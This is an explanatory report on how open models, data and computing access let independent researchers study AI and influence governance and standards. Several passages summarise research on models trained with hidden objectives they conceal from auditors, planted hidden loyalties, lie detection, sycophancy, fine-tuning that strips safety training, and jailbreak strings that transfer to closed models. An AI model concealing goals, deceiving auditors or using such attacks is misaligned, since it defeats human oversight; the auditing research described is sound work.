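# Supporting open AI research so that independent researchers can take part in governance and standard-setting

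## Who counts as an independent AI researcher, and what is an open research ecosystem?

Independent AI research is the study of AI systems by people whom the systems' developers do not employ, direct or choose. These researchers might test whether chatbots give dangerous advice or examine how models store facts. The work matters to governments because they are writing rules for a technology whose developers hold most of the information about it. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, a workshop account from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI-testing group Humane Intelligence, on the usual practice, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Benesch, Geurkink and colleagues (2022), seven researchers writing to the White House science office, compared this to letting only carmakers run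 safety tests on cars. They wanted governments to consider outside research alongside company research.

Many outside researchers work within an open research ecosystem, which consists of models, data and code that anyone can study, the computing time to run them, and the funders and communities that support the work. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers on a chat server, is part of this ecosystem, as is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle that trains language models and publishes nearly everything about them.

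### What makes a researcher independent

A researcher's independence depends on at least three things: who employs them, who pays for the work, and who controls what they may publish. Researchers are often independent in one or two of these respects but not the others.

Someone who studies a developer's models while employed by that developer is not independent, however honest the work. People who are not employees may still have a financial stake in the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading companies, notes that many experts on the most advanced models hold shares in the firms that make them. A researcher who left such a firm two years ago may still have a large part of her savings in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that letting companies pick their own auditors has caused recurring trouble in other industries, which is why being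 chosen by the developer counts against independence, as being employed by it does.

Researchers can be independent of one company without being independent of the industry. An engineer at one AI company who tests a competitor's model is independent of the competitor, but hardly neutral. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, for which Benesch and colleagues wrote, requires its members to work independently of the technology industry as a whole. It is less strict about credentials, and counts journalists, civil society researchers and community scientists as well as academics. Benesch and colleagues argued that agencies should not require a university post for access to data, but should judge applicants on their expertise, their ability to protect privacy, and their freedom from commercial interests. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation of software that scores defendants before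 trial, is a good precedent because reporters at ProPublica produced it.

Funding is harder to trace than employment. Benesch and colleagues objected to a programme in which the US National Science Foundation and Amazon jointly paid for research on fairness in AI. A professor with such a grant doesn't work for the industry but is partly funded by it. Support in kind raises the same problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as under the researcher's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits on a company's service as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. This may slightly overstate the independence that philanthropic grants provide, since foundations have their own priorities and may not renew.

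Adan and colleagues make publication central to their definition of independence. Independent evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep going over time. A team that is free to publish but loses its access partway through its work fails the last condition. When Adan and colleagues reviewed twelve African evaluation projects, they found that teams who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the framework, which counts control of infrastructure as a factor in independence, and twelve projects is a small sample. Still, the review identifies a form of dependence that checking who pays the evaluators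 would miss.

Academics usually work outside AI companies and can publish freely, unless they have signed an agreement that lets a company review their findings in return for access, but their funding is often mixed. Staff of non-profit research groups also work outside the companies, though a small group may depend on two or three funders, and its contracts to test unreleased models may limit what it can publish. Volunteers vary the most. A volunteer may be a student or may write software for an AI company on weekdays, and an unpaid project can still depend on donated computing time. Unaffiliated individuals answer to no one and need no approval to publish, but they have the least protection and may be the easiest for a company to stop. Benesch and colleagues point out that technology companies have revoked the access of people who used their own tools and accounts to study the companies'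 systems.

### From closed models to open-source AI

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. To produce the file, a developer needs training data, code to clean the data, and code to run the training. The developer can then publish all, some, or none of the weights, data, and code.

With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, outsiders have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but nothing in between. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines, look at its internal activity (white-box access) and fine-tune it, which means training it further on data of their choice. But they generally lack a record of how the model was trained. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains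 the standard definition of open-source software, argues in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that nobody can fully inspect why a model gives a certain output without the code and information about the data. Its example is an experiment that weights alone would not have allowed, in which researchers added new facts to the training data of Olmo, Ai2's language model, and watched the model memorise or forget them.

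In October 2024, after a long public drafting process, the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. An open-source AI system, under this definition, is one that people are free to use for any purpose, study, modify and share. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to release:

- the parameters, on terms that the Open Source Initiative approves;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
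- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data rule is the contentious part, because it does not require developers to hand over all their training data. They must describe all of it, including how it was obtained, selected, labelled and filtered. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sort the data into four classes. Developers must share data that they may legally pass on, and must say where others can find data that is public online or can be obtained elsewhere, including for a fee. They must describe data that nobody may share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The Open Source Initiative argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it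 out of medicine. Critics answer that nobody can reproduce the model without the data. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, calls both positions legitimate and doubts that any single definition can satisfy both camps. In November 2026 the Open Source Initiative reported, in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), that it had held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future.

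In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), the group of large advanced economies, adopted four non-binding labels that grade how open a model is instead of classing it as either open or closed. The table adds closed models at the top for comparison.

| Label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | No | No | No | Developer's terms |
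| Weights available | Yes | Not required | Not required | Yes, for example on commercial use |
| Open weights | Yes | Not required | Not required | None |
| Open-source AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a detailed description where sharing is legally or technically impossible | None |
| Open-source AI with open data | Yes | Yes | Yes, all of it | None |

In everyday speech "open-weight" covers both "weights available" and "open weights", and companies often say "open source" for either.

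Very few well-known models reach the lower rows. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found that none of sixteen notable open releases shipped the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition asks for. The ten points printed beside Mozilla's count are from the older definition for software, which has no data rule. RedMonk found much the same with the G7 labels. Of the 40 models in its sample that were not closed, half were "weights available", half were "open weights", and none was open source.

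"None" here depends on which models were sampled. RedMonk left out Olmo and EleutherAI's Pythia, which do come with data, code and weights, because they were not competitive with the models it tracks. Both were among the five models that passed when volunteers tested models against the Open Source Initiative's definition, though the organisation does not treat that exercise as certification. Mozilla's own report opens with a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Fully open models exist, but they are mostly not the ones people use. Popular open models usually come with weights but not the data and training code, so a researcher who needs those usually has to settle for a weaker model.

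Openness is also different from independence. Companies make most of the popular open-weight models. Outsiders may be free to study these models, but they have no say in whether a company keeps its next one closed. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

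### Governance, standards and three ways of taking part

AI governance means the rules for how organisations build, test and use AI, and the bodies that make and enforce those rules. The rules include laws, regulators' guidance, agreements between states and companies' own safety policies. Laws tend to be broad. For example, a law may require a developer to test for serious risks without defining a proper test. Technical standards fill such gaps. They are agreed documents that set out how to do something, such as how to run a test and what to record. Standards are usually voluntary, but they have more influence when contracts or laws refer to them. In the European Union, a firm that follows a "harmonised standard" can gain a legal presumption that it complies with the law.

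Standard-setting is mostly committee work. Someone writes a draft, members and sometimes the public comment on it, the committee revises it, and the members approve it by consensus or a vote. The main international bodies are ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations.

An outsider can take part in this process by producing evidence, commenting on drafts, or helping to make decisions. People tend to call all three "participation", which hides large differences in power.

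Producing evidence means doing research that rule-makers can use, and roles are unequal even in this work. In 2025 several governments' AI safety institutes ran a joint test of AI agents. Kenyan staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and are named as co-authors on the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. They connect such cases to what an earlier scholar called the "paradox of participation", in which people from poorer countries get a formal place in governance while others set the priorities and allocate the resources.

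Commenting influences the text of a rule more directly, and companies can do it too. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an outline for a standard on testing AI, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, responded with *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). The Forum asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI and referred NIST to the Forum's own technical reports on the subject. An independent researcher can comment on the same outline, but would probably have only an evening to write the response and no series of reports to cite.

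Deciding means having a vote or being able to hold up consensus by objecting. Drafting the text guarantees neither. NIST planned to offer its draft as a starting point for an international standard, and said it would then have no more influence on the result than a typical contributor to a national standards body. According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), its staff spent three months helping to draft the text of the G7 labels and took part in the negotiations, online and in Paris. That is much more than commenting, but the ministers approved the document.

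### The claim as a chain

The case for supporting open research as a way to widen governance has three steps. Support gives researchers access to models, data and computing time, they use that access to produce research, and the research gives them influence over rules and standards. Benesch and colleagues asked for something close to this in 2022, when they urged the US government to fund research outside industry and to open up systems and data to it. They separately asked for independent researchers to have a part in carrying out the country's AI law, so presumably they did not expect good research alone to secure that role.

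Any of the steps can fail. A grant does not give researchers access to a closed model's weights, and freely available weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations Development Programme figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Researchers who have access may still produce little research, or study questions that no rule-maker is asking. The last step, influence on the rules, is the hardest to show. A citation in a consultation document is weak evidence of it, and a clause that changed after a finding was published is better evidence only if the clause would not have changed anyway.

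The chances of success at each step also multiply, so if each of the three steps worked half the time, one supported project in eight would affect a rule. Support might still be worthwhile, since a single finding can matter a great deal. But that is a much weaker claim than "open models democratise AI governance", and it needs evidence at every step.

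## What can outside researchers do with open models that they cannot do with closed ones?

Outside researchers can learn a fair amount about a closed model by sending it questions and reading the answers. One bad answer is enough to show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice. But a regulator will usually want to know more, such as how often the chatbot does this and whether the developer's fix removed the fault or only hid it. To find out, researchers need to see more of the model than its answers, so they have to work on an open model unless a company gives them that access to a closed one.

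### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) matched the common ways of testing a model to the access each one needs. The table broadly follows their scheme.

| What the researcher has | What research it allows | Where outsiders can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test questions, hand-written attacks, automated search for harmful prompts | Any model |
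| Token probabilities | Measures of confidence, attacks guided by the probabilities | Open-weight models; some closed models, in part |
| Activations and gradients | Interpretability, attacks calculated from the model's internals | Open-weight models |
| Weights to retrain | Fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities, building models with planted faults | Open-weight models; a few closed ones, within limits |
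| Training data and code | Tracing a fault to its source, searching the data for harmful material | Fully open models |

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and then picks one. Many interfaces show only the chosen token. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where it would be crucial to know how confident the model was in its first choice. A researcher can ask a chatbot for a percentage, but the answer is generated text and may not match the probabilities inside the model. Some routine measurements also need these probabilities. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers cannot calculate average precision, a common score for classifiers, when an interface omits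 them.

Researchers can also study an open model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. This is difficult because one unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because the model stores more concepts than a layer has dimensions (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). To address this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. They hope that each pattern will represent one recognisable thing, such as fraudulent email.

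Training sparse autoencoders for a whole model is expensive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published a ready-made set, *Gemma Scope*, for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, citing the cost to researchers outside industry as one reason. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) prov ​ides tools for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing them took about 110 petabytes of storage, and together they have more than a trillion parameters. Few universities could pay for this. Outside researchers can now start from the finished tools, though only for the models Google chose to cover.

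Researchers who have the weights can also retrain the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the models often keep the ability to fulfill them. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of the safety training. Someone who only sent prompts to those models could easily have overestimated how safe they were.

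Access to training data is rarer. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Pythia, EleutherAI's fully open family of small models, also includes copies of each model saved at many points during training, so researchers can look for when a behaviour appeared and what data the model was trained on before then. Most open-weight models don't allow this, so Michaelov and colleagues rate open weights as only sometimes sufficient for explaining a model's internal mechanisms.

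### Results that others can check

Closed models also change, sometimes in the middle of a study. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models' predictions about materials for 18 months and found that one model's error shifted sharply within a day in November 2024, when OpenAI changed the interface.

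A chat product may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software in addition to the language model. If its behaviour shifts, an outsider can't tell whether the company changed the model or one of the other parts.

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how much published research depends on models that may disappear. Of 74,029 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2026, 20,575 used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of these, 71.6% used at least one version that the provider has since deprecated (marked for retirement). That figure overstates the damage so far, because a deprecated model may still run, and a paper that compares ten models can survive the loss of one. So far, 34.3% of the papers have used at least one model that has already been shut down, and for about 7% (1,348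 papers), every closed model they used is gone. Most of these papers are recent, so the numbers will probably rise. In medicine, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found a median of 538 days between a paper's publication and the retirement of the model it used. Many authors also leave out the exact version they tested, which appeared in only 14% of the mentions of closed models that Dong and colleagues counted.

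Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model's weights can run the same test on the same model years later, although different hardware or software can alter the results somewhat. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can repeat the training from the weights alone, but repeating a test doesn't require that. Being able to repeat a test matters if the research is meant to inform a rule. A company that dislikes a finding about its closed model can reply that it has since updated the model, and the researcher may then be unable to show that the finding was ever right. Companies could avoid much of this problem by letting researchers choose an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that gave such assurances.

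### Are outputs enough for an audit?

*Frontier AI Auditing* noted in January 2026 that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because it cannot rule out failures. One bad answer shows that the model can fail, but a tester who finds none has shown only that the inputs she tried were safe, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

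Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model slants its answers towards each user's politics. With only the outputs, all she can do is collect conversations in which it doesn't seem to slant them. If she also has the activations, she can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no information on which to base a slant, which is much better evidence than the conversations. But a capable model's activations probably do encode a user's stated politics, in which case she learns only that a slant is possible.

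Cen and Alur (2024) are more positive about black-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They treat it as the minimum for an informative audit. They point out that outputs show how the system would behave in practice, and that the same tests work whatever the model's internal structure. They don't claim it is always sufficient, and they leave open which audits need more access.

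There is some experimental evidence that access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors find hidden problems. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, ran an "auditing game" with a language model they had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model's hidden objective was to exploit such preferences, and further training taught it to conceal this. Teams who knew none of this had to find out what was wrong with the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, while the team limited to the programming interface did not.

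This supports Casper and colleagues, but only a handful of teams took part, and they may have differed in skill as well as in access. The result also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which most open-weight models are released without. A later experiment suggests that the data isn't always necessary. Researchers had published a version of the model rebuilt on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. *Diff Mining* (2026) examined how the extra training had changed the scores this version gave to possible next tokens. The tokens that stood out, "chocolate" among them, pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. An outsider could not do this with a closed model without access to its token scores and to a copy from before the extra training.

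Deeper access doesn't always help, however. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied pieces of text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format, and it didn't look inside the model under investigation. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse overall, and on the models hardest to audit they often made the agent less successful.

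The result partly reflects the agent, a small model that often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it. The best tool reads only the model's outputs, but it requires control over the exact text that goes into the model, which chat products don't usually give. Sheshadri and colleagues could make the comparison only because they had open-weight models they could plant the behaviours in. Anyone can now download the 56 models and try a better tool on them.

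### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how much an auditor gains from deeper access, compared with more data or more computing power. Companies resist giving access because they fear losing trade secrets. If extra data could do the same job, auditors and companies would have something to bargain over. The framework has seven steps:

1. Choose the audit task, and with it the property of the model that the auditor wants to measure.
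2. Choose a score for how well the auditor does.
3. Design a "probe", a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and predicts the property.
4. List the resources that an auditor might be short of, and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test the probe at every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
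7. Draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, as contour lines on a map join places of equal height.

If a line connects "much access, little data" to "little access, much data", it shows how much extra data an auditor needs to make up for having less access. Without such a line, extra data cannot make up for the missing access. Researchers can apply the framework only where they already have every level of access, so Goyal and colleagues used models that they had trained themselves or could download. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (their measure of computing power) and the level of access, and ran every combination 64 times. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. The next added a raw score or token probabilities, and the rest added the model's layers one at a time, working back from the output.

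| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a developer passing off the model's response to another query | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

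On the fairness task, deeper access made little difference. The classifiers gave yes-or-no answers about made-up cases, and the probe estimated the gap between the two groups' rates of "yes". A gap of 1 would mean that everyone in one group got a yes and nobody in the other did. Seeing the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This is to be expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs more of them.

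In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With only the yes-or-no answer, the probes scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, perhaps because it keeps traces of the query that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further improvement. This may be the most important of the three results for governance, because a company under audit can have a motive to cheat, and in this task no number of ordinary outputs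 would have exposed the cheating.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which the four language models judged simple statements true or false, some under instructions to deceive. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction, and scored it as before, with lies in place of false responses. Most of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the score on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, the probe scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts without it.

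With the largest probe, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts from Mistral and their token probabilities scored 0.883. An auditor who could also see the layer nearest the output needed only 180 transcripts to score 0.884. A company that refused to show that layer could therefore have made up for it by supplying nearly seventeen times as many transcripts. On Gemma the ratio was about thirty to one (0.932 with 3,000 transcripts, against 0.930 with the extra layer and 100). On Llama and Qwen, no amount of data that Goyal and colleagues tried was enough. On Qwen, the score was 0.983 with the layer and 100 transcripts, but only 0.884 with 3,000 transcripts and no layer. So a regulator could not work out the ratio on one model and write it into a rule for all of them.

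The rates also apply to only one kind of lie. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, the models gave wrong answers to hazardous questions from users who had stated a harmful purpose, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often worsened the results on new kinds of lies. The probes may have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to deceive, which is easier than recognising lies in general.

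### Do the findings hold for closed models?

Lawmakers worry most about the strongest models, which are closed. Much of the value of research on open models therefore depends on whether its findings also apply to closed ones.

Some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from open models. Researchers used an open model's internals to calculate a string of text that broke its safeguards, and the same string then worked on the closed models. Outside researchers can check whether an attack transfers by trying it on a closed model.

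Rates of bad behaviour measured in open models may not hold for closed ones. *SayDo* (2026) asked six models what an imagined robot should do in hazardous situations, then put the models in control of a simulated robot arm. In the three open-weight models, the rate of unsafe actions was 65 percentage points higher when they controlled the arm than in chat. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, Claude Fable 5.2 and two GPT models, showed no measurable rise. Someone who tested only the open models would have concluded that a model's chat answers are a poor guide to what it does with a robot, which was not true of the closed models.

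Six models is a small sample, but a larger comparison also found a wide gap. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median rate of safety violations of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 closed ones. Openness may not be the cause. GPT-3.5, an old closed model, had a rate of 93.3%, so a model's age seems to matter, and its size may too. Researchers also tend to study small open models, with a median size of 8 billion parameters in the papers that Dong and colleagues examined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, but the smaller models in most open research are probably further behind.

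It seems safest to treat a rate measured on an open model as a fact about that model only, and a newly discovered type of failure as a reason to test other models for it. Outsiders can run that test on a closed model themselves if the failure shows up in outputs, but not if it shows up only in activations. A researcher who finds signs of concealment in Llama's activations cannot look for the same signs in Claude or GPT, and has to rely on the company, or someone it gives access to, to do so.

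## How do open research communities organise themselves and make decisions?

Building and releasing a fully open model such as Pythia, which lets outsiders trace a fault back to the training data, takes months of work and a lot of computing time. Someone has to decide what to train, who may use the machines and when to publish. A project that anyone can join does not necessarily let everyone make these decisions. In open research communities, as in the bodies that write rules, producing evidence, commenting and deciding are separate activities.

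### Four ways to run an open project

EleutherAI, BigScience, the Swiss AI Initiative and Marin have all trained language models in the open, but they divide authority differently. Hugging Face, a company that runs a leading website for sharing AI models, coordinated BigScience. The non-profit Open Athena employs Marin's staff.

| | EleutherAI | BigScience | Swiss AI Initiative | Marin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
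| Who may join | Anyone on its chat server | Invited researchers, then anyone who answered an open call | Mainly researchers at Swiss public institutions | Anyone may propose an experiment |
| Who sets the agenda | Core team for the main software, volunteers for their own projects | Working groups, with Hugging Face having the final say | The institutions | Mainly Open Athena's staff |
| Who controls the computing time | Core team, largely on donated machines | Hugging Face, on a French public supercomputer | The national supercomputing centre | Staff, who admit developers one by one |
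| Who answers for a release | Nobody formally until 2023, then the institute | Hugging Face, in practice | The institutions | Open Athena |
| What happened to it | Became a non-profit institute | Ended in 2022 after training BLOOM | Released Apertus in 2025 | Grew from one full-time employee to ten |

Volunteers on the chat service Discord started EleutherAI in July 2020 to build an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3. By February 2022 they had released a large training dataset, the Pile, and a series of models with up to 20 billion parameters. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own account of its methods, compares them to open-source software development. Members share code and results in public, other people spot mistakes, and newcomers learn by helping with an existing project. For example, a public notebook for turning text into pictures attracted many users who made their own variants.

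The group became a non-profit institute in early 2023. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed one of its developers about how it makes decisions. The core team makes the final decisions about its two main pieces of software, a library for training models and a tool for running the same tests on many models. Dozens of users rely on the library in production and thousands rely on the testing tool, so a careless change could break many people's work. Volunteers have more freedom elsewhere. They run their own projects in separate channels, and when someone suggests an idea the staff have no time for, the staff may ask that person to lead it.

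BigScience was a one-year workshop to train BLOOM, a large multilingual model, on Jean Zay, a supercomputer the French government made available. The organisers started with 200 to 300 invitations, then put out an open call. They wrote to people outside their networks and looked for researchers in regions they were missing, such as South America. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries contributed.

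Few AI projects have had such a broad membership, but Hugging Face kept most of the control. Most of its employees took part, between 12 and 45 of them full-time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. Much of the work still went through committees, which the EleutherAI developer thought was an inefficient way to run research. That is one person's view, and EleutherAI prefers a small core team. But 1,000 people probably could not have agreed on the design of one model in a year if nobody had been able to overrule them.

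When the BigScience workshop ended, members took its code and techniques to companies including Mistral and Cohere, and Hugging Face used what it had learned in its own software. A fixed end date means a project doesn't have to keep its volunteers for years, but it also leaves the sponsor to maintain the model and answer for it. BigScience tried to limit misuse in advance by releasing its model, BLOOM, under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. Under the G7's labels, a model with such limits counts only as "weights available".

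The Swiss AI Initiative depends on institutions instead of volunteers. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead it, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre supplies the computing time. Mozilla's report opens with the initiative's model, Apertus. A regulator with a question about Apertus knows whom to ask. Outsiders can study everything that went into the model, but the institutions make the decisions.

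Similar public projects show some of the drawbacks of this design. OpenGPT-X brought together ten German organisations to build a model for the European Union's official languages, and the grant agreement set each partner's tasks. AI Singapore, which makes models for Southeast Asian languages at a national university, requires a contract for most outside contributions. One of its developers acknowledged that this involves "some bureaucracy". A volunteer with only a little time could contribute more easily at EleutherAI. However, public bodies can bring together organisations that might not otherwise cooperate. Competitors have worked together through the National Library of Norway, according to its developer, because the library favours none of them.

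Marin opens up the research process as well as the results. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024, and all its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin uses "open" to mean that it shares its discussions, code, weights and data sources, and the results of both failed and successful experiments, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper from another open-model project. Each experiment has a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Marin invites anyone to try out a new architecture, dataset or test.

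Before a large training run, the Marin team publishes a forecast of the model's loss (its error in predicting text), and then shows the run live. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that two earlier runs came within 1% of their forecasts. Because the forecast is public, the team can't quietly drop it if a run goes badly. The team also publishes its mistakes, which a closed developer could fix without telling anyone. Near the end of training a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, it found contamination from a maths dataset, so it cleaned the data and repeated the final phase.

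Marin is easier to watch than to take part in. According to its guide for internal developers, newcomers need someone on the team to add them to the project's cloud account before they can run anything on its machines. Marin's models are also still behind those of the companies. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) estimates that Snowball, the model Marin released in October 2026, is nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of a similar size. A much larger Marin model, with 535 billion parameters, finished its main phase of training on 5 November.

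### What developers of 14 projects reported

A small group makes the main decisions in most other open projects too. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They started with 250 heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face. None were from community-run projects, so they added some they knew of, including EleutherAI, BigScience and Masakhane, a grassroots network for African languages. One researcher labelled the themes in each transcript and another checked the labels. After ten interviews the team was finding no major new themes, but it continued interviewing to include more kinds of project.

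The developers gave social, economic and technical reasons for working in the open, and often more than one. AI Singapore wanted to stop the benefits of AI from ending up with one company or country. The Norwegian library's developer thought taxpayers should get whatever the library was allowed to release. Developers at SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, wanted a model that understood Thai culture, and one said nobody would know how good their model was if it stayed internal. OpenGPT-X began as an attempt to reproduce GPT-3 for scientific reasons.

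Some developers wanted common tools for training and testing models, but the study does not list a say in AI regulation among their motives. The interviewers may not have asked about it directly. Still, this is a problem for anyone who hopes supporting open research will bring new people into governance, because many developers may have joined to build a model for their own language or to get a better job.

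Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five types, according to who runs them:

- a single company, as with Meta's Llama;
- a single research institute, as with Ai2's Olmo;
- several organisations under a joint agreement, as with OpenGPT-X;
- a community with a non-profit sponsor, as with EleutherAI;
- a community with a company sponsor, as with BigScience.

It can be hard to distinguish a non-profit sponsor from a company. The study classifies Aya, a multilingual model, under both at different points because the non-profit arm of the startup Cohere coordinated it.

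How much outsiders can do depends heavily on the stage of the work. While a project trains its base model, it mostly works with chosen partners, and it usually does the later training that makes the model useful and safe internally. After release, anyone can test the model, adapt it or report faults. A developer at SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit, gave practical reasons for limiting who takes part in training, saying that few people in Poland know how to train a large model and that involving 300 people would be very inefficient. But the people who train the model also choose its data and languages, and those who join after release can only partly make up for what was left out.

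The study mostly covers successful, well-known projects, so it offers little evidence about why others collapse. The interviewees were developers, who may describe their own projects favourably, and the researchers did not separately interview ordinary contributors or users. One of the study's four authors works at Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects in the sample. The sample leaves out Marin, although the study recommends that others experiment with Marin's approach.

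The study recommends that governments pay for computing time, data work and software maintenance as well as models, and require permissive licences for AI research they fund. It says companies should donate computing time and consider EleutherAI's mixture of central control and volunteer projects, and that open-source foundations could offer neutral ground and administrative support. Most of these recommendations would suit the people interviewed, and the study did not test whether any of them work. The advice on maintenance probably has the best support, since several developers described software or communities that had suffered from a lack of time or staff.

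### Who controls the data

Communities also have to decide who may use the data they collect. Open research usually makes data available to everyone, but this does not suit every community. Companies have little commercial reason to build speech technology for te reo Māori, the indigenous language of New Zealand. Mozilla describes how Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of the country, has been building it. The broadcaster uses a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, which is designed to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them.

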